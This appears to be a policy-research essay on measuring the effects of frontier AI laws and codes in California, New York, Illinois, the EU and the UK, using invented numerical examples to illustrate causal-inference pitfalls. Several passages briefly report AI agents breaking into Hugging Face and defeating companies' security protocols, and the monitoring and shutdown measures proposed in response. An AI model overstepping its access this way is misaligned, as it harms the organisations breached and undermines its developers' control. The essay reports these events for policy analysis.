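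Take two invented developers that each run 20 tests per release without SB 53 and eventually 32 because of it. One makes the change when the governor signs the law, and the other waits for the first enforcement action. Each releases the same number of models before signing, between signing and legal effect, between legal effect and first enforcement, and afterward. This is what a before-and-after comparison would find:

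| Date chosen as the start | Developer that acts at signing | Developer that waits for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | +12 | +4 |
| Legal effect | +6 | +6 |
| First enforcement | +4 | +12 |

The law leads both developers to run 12 more tests per release, but comparing releases before and after the date in the statute gives an estimate of 6 for each. This is because the early mover was already running 32 tests on half of its "before" releases, while the late mover was still running 20 on half of its "after" releases.

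A researcher who tries every date and keeps the one with the largest estimate is more likely to mistake chance for an effect, and in real data the largest jump might come right after Mythos. The search would give the right answer here because nothing else changes in the example. It is safer to drop the releases between signing and first enforcement and compare only the earliest with the latest, which gives 12 for both developers. But this comparison would cover more than a year and include Mythos, the federal response and probably the summer break-ins.

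The choice of date also affects whether researchers can separate the effects of SB 53 from those of the EU duties. If SB 53 began to influence developers on its effective date, the EU duties had already applied for 152 days without it. If its influence began at signing, that period shrinks to 58 days, and researchers can no longer use the November release to separate the two rules. If developers reacted as soon as Wiener announced the disclosure duties, SB 53 began to influence them 24 days before the EU duties applied.

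### Studying single releases

An event study looks for a sudden change right after a dated event. A shorter period around the event leaves less time for anything else to interfere. The method is popular in finance, where share prices can react to news within minutes, but safety testing takes much longer. A developer that released a model in February 2026 probably did much of the testing in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

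Models also differ from one release to the next, so the number of tests can jump without any new rule. Comparing the jump at the rule's date with the jumps at other times has the same limit as other comparisons over time. Six releases give only five jumps to compare, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.2.

The effects of different events are especially hard to separate when the events happen in the same week. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 on May 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Trump's order on early access followed on June 2 and the House draft on June 4. An event study could show that a developer changed its policy that week, but not which of the three events prompted the change, unless the developer gave a reason or the change matched only one of them.

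Event studies are much more convincing when an authority orders one company to do something specific immediately. When Anthropic shut off two models after the June export-control order, the timing and the company's explanation left little doubt about the cause. The EU's first formal requests for information might allow similar studies of what developers hand over. But most duties in frontier AI rules concern ongoing practices such as risk assessment, which developers can change gradually.

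### Provisions found in only one rule

A change in a practice is better evidence of a rule's effect if only that rule requires the practice. The EU code, for example, covers large-scale manipulation of the public, which none of the US state bills in CSIS's comparison include among their catastrophic risks. If a developer first tested for manipulation in autumn 2025, the code would be a better explanation than SB 53. Mythos would explain little, because the alarm about it concerned hacking. The developer might still have acted because of an approaching election or a customer's request. Evaluators also couldn't tell from this change which rule had increased hacking tests, since both the EU code and SB 53 cover that risk.

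The EU's transition period allows a comparison within one company. Models that came onto the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For up to two years, a developer may be selling a new model that is subject to the EU's duties and an older one that is still exempt. Both models have the same owners and managers and were on the market during the same public alarms. If the developer keeps the required technical documentation only for the new model, the EU duties are a likely reason. The comparison is weaker for safety testing, because developers would probably test their newest and most capable models most thoroughly anyway.

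A rule can also be a weaker explanation for a practice that it does not require. Bullock says that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms. If that is enough, the law did not compel the greater detail in competitors' frameworks. The EU code does not fully explain the difference either, since xAI also signed its safety chapter. The competitors' own policies or their customers' demands may explain much of it.

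### What the 2027 and 2028 start dates can add

New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, so their columns in a table of releases will be identical, as the EU and SB 53 columns were above. California's first public summary of safety incidents is also due by that date. Researchers may be able to separate the combined effect of the two new laws from the effects of the older ones, but for most provisions they will not be able to separate the effect of New York's law from that of Illinois's.

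Even the joint effect may be small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a template that has effectively become a national standard, so companies that comply with SB 53 already do much of what the new laws require. But reporting deadlines differ, with New York and Illinois requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with fifteen days in California. If developers that used to take ten days started reporting within three, the new deadlines would be a more likely cause than SB 53. Researchers would need the dates of confidential reports to see this, and there may be very few reports.

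New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If it added a requirement in June 2027, for example, the separate start date would help researchers distinguish the requirement's effects from those of the Illinois law. Developers would probably see a draft first and might respond before the rule took effect, so researchers would also need to consider the proposal date.

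Illinois's independent audits may offer the best opportunity to isolate the effect of one rule. They begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the law's first provisions take effect, and neither California nor New York requires them. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins, so there could eventually be a few different start dates. Illinois will also require large developers to publish a safety framework starting the same day, but California has required this since 2026, so the Illinois requirement should change little for companies already under SB 53.

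Researchers would have to start collecting data before 2028, since developers may hire auditors or tidy their records early. They would also have to distinguish the audits from the outside model evaluations that the EU code already requires in some cases. If Congress passed the House draft, it would create federal audits and block state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Illinois's audits might then never begin if a court decided that SB 315 was one of those laws.

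## Developers who help write the rules they are judged by

California and New York considered compulsory outside checks on frontier developers before Illinois did. According to CSIS, California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. New York legislators also dropped one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Companies can evidently change a rule before it affects their conduct. This is endogenous adoption, in which a rule's content or timing depends on the conduct, or expected conduct, of those it covers.

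Developers can affect which rules they are judged by in three main ways. Legislators may copy what firms already do or plan to do, or they may weaken a draft until firms can accept it. When a rule is voluntary, the firms that join may be the ones that already comply.

### Which way each form misleads

In this invented example, a rule applies to firm A but not to firm B. In the year before the rule, A ran 20 tests and B ran 12. B stays at 12, so the difference-in-differences estimate is the increase in A's tests.

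| How the rule came about | A's tests under the rule | A's tests without it | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators copied A's plans | 30 | 30 | +10 | 0 |
| Legislators cut the requirement from 40 tests to 22 | 22 | 20 | +2 | +2 |
| A chose to join a voluntary code | 26 | 25 | +6 | +1 |

Copying A's plan into the rule makes the rule look more effective than it is, because A had already decided to run 30 tests. If A had reached 30 tests before the first year of data, the rule's estimated effect would correctly be zero.

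When legislators weaken a rule before passing it, the estimate is right for the version that passed but not for the original draft, which would have added 20 tests instead of 2. A company could lobby to weaken a law and later cite the small effect as proof that such laws are pointless. The estimate would also miss any tests that A added while the tougher draft was pending, perhaps to persuade legislators that the draft was unnecessary.

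A voluntary code looks too effective for a different reason. A was going to add 5 tests anyway, which made joining cheap.

SB 53 combines at least two of these forms, copying and weakening. Copying inflates the estimate and weakening makes it a poor guide to stricter rules, so a researcher can't correct for endogenous adoption by always adjusting in the same direction.

### From company policies to law

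Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Later that month, leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish such frameworks, which these three already had. CSIS thinks the commitments' light-touch text probably reflects negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the Seoul summit.

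The EU's AI Act then imposed broadly worded duties on developers of the most capable models and left the details to the code of practice. Many of the people who worked on the code also influenced American legislation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair of the transparency group and co-wrote the California report that SB 53 drew on. Largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, also gave their views in both places.

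Developers did not get everything they wanted. The industry argued that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluation, but exempts models that are similar enough to one already considered safe, as well as developers that cannot find qualified evaluators.

CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found a great deal of alignment between the code and the companies' frameworks. Copying from the frameworks into the code would explain this, but companies may also have revised their frameworks to match drafts of the code. CSIS calls the process "coevolution", which seems right and makes it hard to tell which came first.

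When Senator Scott Wiener expanded California's SB 53 in July 2025, he said that it codified the voluntary commitments of companies like Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and would create a level playing field. Around the same time, Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law covering only the largest developers, and it later endorsed SB 53. But SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft and tampering, whereas CSIS found no security measures in Anthropic's proposal.

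Legislators then narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September. The changes included these:

| | Earlier draft | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
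| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments for models used internally | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Certain critical safety incidents | Reportable even without actual harm | Reportable only if harm results |

Some of these changes also reduced the evidence available for judging the law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public documents can't justify trust in a frontier developer, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors with secure access could check the company's claims against those details. By dropping the audits, California gave up a possible influence on developers' conduct and one of the few ways outsiders could learn about it. The narrower definition of an incident may also have contributed to the state's conclusion that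 OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### Capture or expertise

One explanation for these changes is regulatory capture, in which companies influence regulation to their own advantage. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to tech industry lobbying. Another explanation is that companies know more than legislators about how to test frontier models, so rules written without them could demand useless tests. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues defends SB 53 partly on this ground. The law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and gives the state some power to check their claims.

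The people involved are hard to divide into industry experts and independent ones. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group and contributed to the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers went to OpenAI, and one of its writers went to the California office that receives incident reports. They moved after finishing work on the report, and the moves are not evidence that anyone slanted it. With so few specialists, companies and governments will often hire the same people.

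Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one way capture might happen, which is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. If so, companies' comments on proposed rules should contain more evidence than other people's. The researchers extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This result is useful, but it concerns written comments to federal agencies, and the pressure on SB 53 came through a state legislature, where much lobbying happens in private. Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching a group's wishes does not by itself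 prove capture.

The changes to SB 53 support different explanations. Raising the revenue threshold spared smaller companies, which is an odd result if the largest developers wanted to burden their competitors. Dropping the audits is harder to explain as deference to experts, since the governor's own expert group had proposed third-party evaluation. There may have been too few qualified auditors in 2025, but the audits would not have been required until 2030.

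A researcher estimating SB 53's effect doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the law's content depended on what companies would accept, whether legislators were yielding to the companies' power or relying on their knowledge. The dispute matters more to a state considering a stricter law. If companies removed the audits because audits would have forced them to change, the state can learn little from SB 53's results about what a law with audits could do.

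### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

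California also changed its rules on September 9, when Newsom signed two bills on independent checks of AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organizations, while AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both bills, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom linked the bills to "recent incidents". Neither bill, as described there, contains the monitoring duty that OpenAI requested. Because bills take months to write, the break-ins may have helped these two become law without being the reason anyone proposed them.

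The governor's order of September 18, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), is a clearer response. It cites AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols as part of the background to his recent actions. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived SB 1047's "kill switch", a way to shut a model down completely. CSIS, whose analysis ran through June 2026, had found that the idea no longer had much support.

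OpenAI's request may have been sincere, self-interested or both. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company and thinks the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura also accepts that advanced models may need the requested protections. A year before its request, OpenAI itself had opposed state requirements, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

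OpenAI had already introduced stronger controls on training and evaluation when it made the request, and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If California adopted the proposal in 2027, it would be writing into law at least part of what OpenAI already did. OpenAI's monitoring would be better than in early 2026, but the amendment would not have caused the improvement. Any effect would be easier to find at a competitor that had not yet made the same changes.

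Rules adopted after an incident can also look effective because more ordinary years tend to follow bad ones. Suppose a developer averages four containment failures a year, has eight in an unlucky year, and returns to four after legislators pass a new rule. In a before-and-after comparison, the rule would appear to have halved the failures. Economists call a similar problem Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter's finding that workers' earnings often fell just before they entered training programs. Some of their later gains would have happened without the training.

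### Signers and non-signers of the EU code

The EU code is the best example of voluntary rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

It is tempting to treat the gap between signers and non-signers as the code's effect. In the invented example, firm A ran 26 tests after joining a voluntary code and firm B ran 12, a gap of 14. The gap has two parts:

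gap = (A with the code − A without it) + (A without the code − B)

14 = (26 − 25) + (25 − 12) = 1 + 13

The code's effect on A is 1 test. The other 13 are selection bias, the gap that would have existed even if A had not signed. Difference-in-differences removes 8 of them, because A was already 8 tests ahead in the first year, but it leaves the 5 that A was about to add anyway. This remaining bias is likely to be a problem in practice, since a company that is expanding its safety team has less to lose by signing.

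Selection can also make a code look worse than it is. A company with a weak record might sign to gain credibility or improve its relations with regulators. In the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI failed and Meta got a higher grade, although xAI had signed the safety chapter and Meta had not. Someone who compared only these two companies might conclude that the code makes companies less safe.

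Even without selection, the comparison would not measure the effect of EU regulation. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and can only choose a different way to show that it does. It may also follow parts of the code as the best available guide to what regulators expect. The difference between Meta and the signatories would then measure, at most, the effect of signing beyond that of the duties that apply to everyone. Because Meta is the only major American developer to refuse outright, the difference would also include the effects of anything else peculiar to Meta, such as a change of leadership or product strategy.

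xAI's partial signature allows a comparison within one company. Researchers could check whether its safety practices improved more than its copyright practices after it signed. But xAI chose which chapter to accept, and it may well have picked the one that required less change.

### Does copying a practice keep it alive?

Even if legislators copied existing practice, supporters of laws like SB 53 can argue that these laws matter because competition might otherwise have weakened that practice. If so, the right comparison is with the weaker practice that would have developed without the law. Wiener's "level playing field" is partly this argument, since a company is more likely to keep paying for safety tests if its competitors have to pay for them too.

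Researchers can test the argument by checking whether practices that the law requires hold steady as competition intensifies while optional ones decline, as they should if it is correct. Suppose a developer runs 20 required tests and 20 optional ones. It drops 1 optional test in a calm year and 6 in a year of fierce competition, but keeps all 20 required tests in both. If the required tests would otherwise have declined in the same way, the law preserved 1 test in the first year and 6 in the second. This comparison assumes that both kinds of test are equally easy to cut, but legislators may have chosen to require the ones that companies were least likely to abandon.

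There is decent evidence that voluntary practices can decline. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Transparency scores also fell that year, though only part of that fall was real, and Zhu counted commitments that had been weakened. None of this shows that competition was the cause, but it makes it hard to assume that voluntary practices would have stayed the same without the rules.

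There is much less evidence that SB 53 stops the decline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law sets no particular standards for risk management and only requires developers to explain their own. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. SB 53 can therefore keep a company from abandoning its framework altogether, but it does much less to protect any particular test or threshold.

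The law does require companies to follow whatever framework is in force. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the claim. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI broke its commitments in the law's first weeks even though they were binding. But one disputed case is little evidence of how often companies would have broken such commitments without the law.

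Making promises binding could even lead companies to weaken them faster. Before 2026, a company that broke a specific promise risked embarrassment, but now it also risks a penalty, so a cautious lawyer might replace "we will run this test before every release" with something vaguer. Competition and legal caution would both produce weaker frameworks, so a researcher who found more weakening after January 2026 could not tell from the text alone whether SB 53 had failed to stop the decline or had contributed to it. Records of the tests would help, because a company that had only made its wording more cautious would still be running them.

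## Comparing the California, New York and Illinois laws

Comparing the California, New York and Illinois laws would at least avoid the selection bias that arises when developers choose whether to sign the EU code, because they can't opt out of a state law. However, the three laws cover the same companies and use largely the same wording.

Researchers need to work from the final texts. In March 2026, the governor signed the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, an amendment that repealed and replaced the entire original RAISE Act.

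### What the three texts require

The final New York text and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both closely follow the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). All three laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering the same ten topics, from danger thresholds to cybersecurity. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

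The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer approaches each topic | Describes "in detail" how it handles each topic | California's wording, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
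| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| First incident summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

A developer that broke its framework three times would owe at most $3 million in California and $7 million in either New York or Illinois. These penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents, but none of the laws sets a civil penalty if it doesn't.

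The whistleblower sections protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies. Kodama and Chen point out that California already protects any employee based there who reports a violation of a statute, so the narrowing matters less when a company breaks the law. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside those roles who sees a grave danger and no violation, whereas Illinois's general whistleblower law does.

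### Which developers and models the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model exceeds the threshold even though neither stage does alone. The laws don't specify whether to count failed runs or the computing used to have a larger model write training data for a smaller one, so two developers could count the same project differently.

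A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one such model. Most of its duties, however, concern only the models above the line:

| Duty | Who has it | Does it extend to the developer's smaller models? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large developers | No |
| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No, though California and Illinois encourage it |
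| Not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk | All frontier developers, in California and Illinois | Yes in California, no in Illinois |

The last row comes from a difference in wording, because California's whistleblower section refers to any foundation model, while the Illinois one refers to frontier models. A safety researcher in San Francisco could have legal protection for reporting a danger from a model even if the company has no duty to report that model's incidents.

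These distinctions became important in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, some of them considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company had not left out a stage that the laws count. Some of the models may still have used more than 10^26 operations, and a commenter on the post guesses that Mythos and Fable did.

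If that guess is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must publish a framework, but state law doesn't require it to publish transparency reports for many of the models it sells. It could also have become a frontier developer by starting to train a larger model that it hasn't released. The earlier estimates that SB 53 covers two to eight companies relied on public information about training, and Kaplan's disclosure shows that such information can be badly wrong.

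Anthropic thinks the compute threshold is too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that since June the company has recommended 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's threshold. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

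McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside the law. This explanation is separate from the narrow definition of an incident, and it could be correct only if OpenAI's models were below the threshold. The California official who said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" could have meant the compute threshold or the definition of an incident. If McCandlish is right, broadening that definition would not have been enough to make OpenAI report the attack.

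Outsiders usually can't check whether a developer is covered, because developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered when it reviews the law's definitions each year. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, but under the final law the department can only advise the legislature.

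From 2027, New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large frontier developers that have registered. A listing will be better evidence that the law covers a company than a framework on the company's website, since the major developers published frameworks before any law required them. But the lists will name companies, not models, and a company that thinks it is below the threshold won't register. A company that wrongly fails to register would risk a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, in each state.

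Not knowing which models are above the law's threshold can badly distort a study. Suppose a developer releases ten models, three of them above the threshold, and SB 53 leads it to run 10 more tests on each of those three. A researcher who assumes the law covers all ten will estimate an average effect of 3 tests per model. Comparing the three with the other seven gives the correct estimate of 10 if the developer runs the extra tests only on those three. If it tests every model the same way, all ten get 10 more tests and the comparison shows no effect.

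### Alleged violations

The threshold could also decide whether a developer has broken the law. For example, the Midas Project claims that OpenAI violated its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks but only requires those frameworks to apply to frontier models. OpenAI could therefore dispute both whether it broke a commitment and whether the law made that commitment binding for this model. The attorney general would probably need the company's training records to answer the second question.

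SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for a developer that breaks its framework. Good faith therefore might not help OpenAI much if it were found to have done both. The severity of the violation affects the size of the penalty.

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek penalties under these laws, so the Midas Project can complain but can't sue for them. A small number of lawsuits would therefore be poor evidence that developers are complying, because the attorney general may instead lack staff, doubt the evidence or prefer to settle privately. California's attorney general was already looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, while New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws before January 2027.

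### Why no developer can serve as the comparison

All three laws set the same compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer that meets them in one state meets them in the other two. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered by Illinois's SB 315, and Brookings had named the same two for California's law.

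A developer could avoid New York's law by staying out of the state, since the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly there, but doing so would be very expensive. Dougherty (2026), writing for Capitol News Illinois, reports that lawmakers say the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. A developer that left all three to avoid their laws would also be too unusual to represent other developers.

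The same firms fall under all three laws, so the strictest provision will tend to determine what they do. Suppose that a developer would run 20 tests on its own, and that California requires 22 while New York and Illinois each require 25. (The real laws don't set numbers.) The developer runs 25. If either New York or Illinois repealed its law, the developer would still run 25 because the other state requires it. Each law seems to have no effect when the other two are in place, though together they add 5 tests.

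A developer can still treat states differently where the duties are easy to separate. For example, it can send New York an incident report on the third day and California a fuller one on the fifteenth. SB 53 also gives special whistleblower protections to staff in California, while the RAISE Act gives nothing comparable to their colleagues in New York. If safety staff in California reported many more concerns than colleagues with similar jobs in New York, the legal protection might explain part of the gap. But this would be hard to tell from the attorney general's annual summary of whistleblower reports, which will be anonymized and aggregated.

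### What the remaining differences can show

These differences let researchers compare the regulators, and the information they receive, for the same incident at the same developer. This comparison can't show whether a law made developers safer, because the laws cover every developer.

From January 2027, developers will have to report critical safety incidents to officials in all three states. The three laws define an incident the same way, so if California decided that a break-in didn't qualify and New York decided that it did, the cause would have to be the officials' judgment or a difference in what the developer told them. The case could also show whether New York's financial regulator asks different questions from California's emergency office. New York's office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, but SB 53 doesn't give California's office that power.

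Only officials could make most of these comparisons, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests. New York may share reports with other governmental bodies, which would make it easier to compare the same case across states. But if officials consult one another before deciding, their decisions are no longer independent, and agreement among them is weaker evidence.

Outsiders will have the annual summaries. California's second and New York's first are both due in January 2028 and should cover roughly the same year. If New York had reviewed six incidents and California four, most of the gap would probably come from reporting or review, since the companies and the definition are nearly the same. A few things could still produce a gap with no difference in how the agencies work:

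- An incident in late December could reach New York within three days and California in the middle of January, so it would appear in different years.
- Illinois's first summary is not due until January 2029 and may cover two years.
- Both California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. New York would still get a copy of each report, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee one to California.

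The different deadlines could also help show whether faster reports are less complete. Suppose a developer's final account of an incident contains 20 important facts. Its report to New York after 72 hours included 8 of them, and its report to California after 15 days included 17. The New York report had 9 fewer facts but reached officials 12 days earlier. One incident would prove little, but several from different developers could show legislators roughly how much information they lose by requiring earlier reports.

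Unfortunately for researchers, a developer may send all three states the same report on the third day. Researchers could then compare that report with any later corrections, though the laws allow developers to amend a report but don't require it. California's deadline also starts at a different point, when the developer discovers an incident, while New York's and Illinois's start once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred. New York may therefore receive early reports about suspected incidents that turn out not to qualify and that California never receives. If New York received more mistaken reports, this wording would be part of the reason, so they wouldn't all be due to careless work under a short deadline.

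The words "in detail" in New York's law allow another comparison. Bullock described xAI's framework as bare but compliant with SB 53. If xAI published a much fuller version around January 2027, New York's law would be a likely reason. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but it doesn't require a framework until 2028 and uses California's weaker wording. But the test depends on how strictly officials read each law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, so California could ask for more detail at the same time.

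Illinois's audits should provide the most new information. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If an auditor finds five broken commitments and the developer had disclosed two of them, the other three directly measure what self-reporting missed, without needing a comparison company.

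Five would be a minimum, because auditors can overlook things too. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. The audit checks whether the developer follows its framework, not whether the framework is good, so a developer can comply more easily by committing to less. The audit doesn't directly cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section of the law. An auditor could still come across an unreported incident while checking compliance with the framework, which has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

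California's attorney general could use the published Illinois audit reports as evidence that a developer had violated SB 53 by not following the same framework. If California brought more cases after 2028, the Illinois law might be the reason.

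## Comparing the EU code of practice with UK voluntary testing

Illinois will rely on private auditors to check frontier developers. The UK government has its own experts test the models, although no law entitles them to do so. The European Commission has a legal right to test them, but its first formal step was to ask developers for information. The UK and EU systems deal with nearly the same companies and models, so comparing them might seem to show whether binding rules or voluntary testing does more for safety.

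### What the EU requires

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 53 requires all of them to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

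The code of practice fills in the details, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and signatories must always examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. For each model, the developer has to:

1. gather evidence about each risk, usually with help from outside evaluators
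2. judge the risk against criteria it set in advance in its safety framework
3. add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable, and go ahead only once it is acceptable
4. explain all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the release date.

Developers must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The code leaves a lot to developers' judgment. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that it names the stages at which developers owe disclosure but lets them decide what is relevant. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, the model refused some tasks. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, as if the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 50. OpenAI's method gives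 a score of 70%, while counting refusals as failures gives 20%. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, but if a competitor chose the other method, the AI Office would receive two scores it couldn't compare.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models itself (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), which can include withdrawing a model from the EU market. It may evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. EU law therefore allows the kind of testing that the UK does, but the AI Office has few people to do it. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

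The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Outsiders know roughly what it asked, but not what the companies answered. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the office expected companies to have worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such providers and describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

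### How the UK gets to test models

In 2023, the UK created what is now the AI Security Institute. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) explain in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the government wanted the institute to monitor the risks of advanced AI but, unlike the EU, chose not to regulate frontier development. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists.

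Developers give the institute access to their models by agreement, usually before release. The institute shares its findings with them and publishes a selection, leaving out commercial secrets and anything that would endanger national security. No UK law requires developers to fix the problems testers find or to wait for the results before launching.

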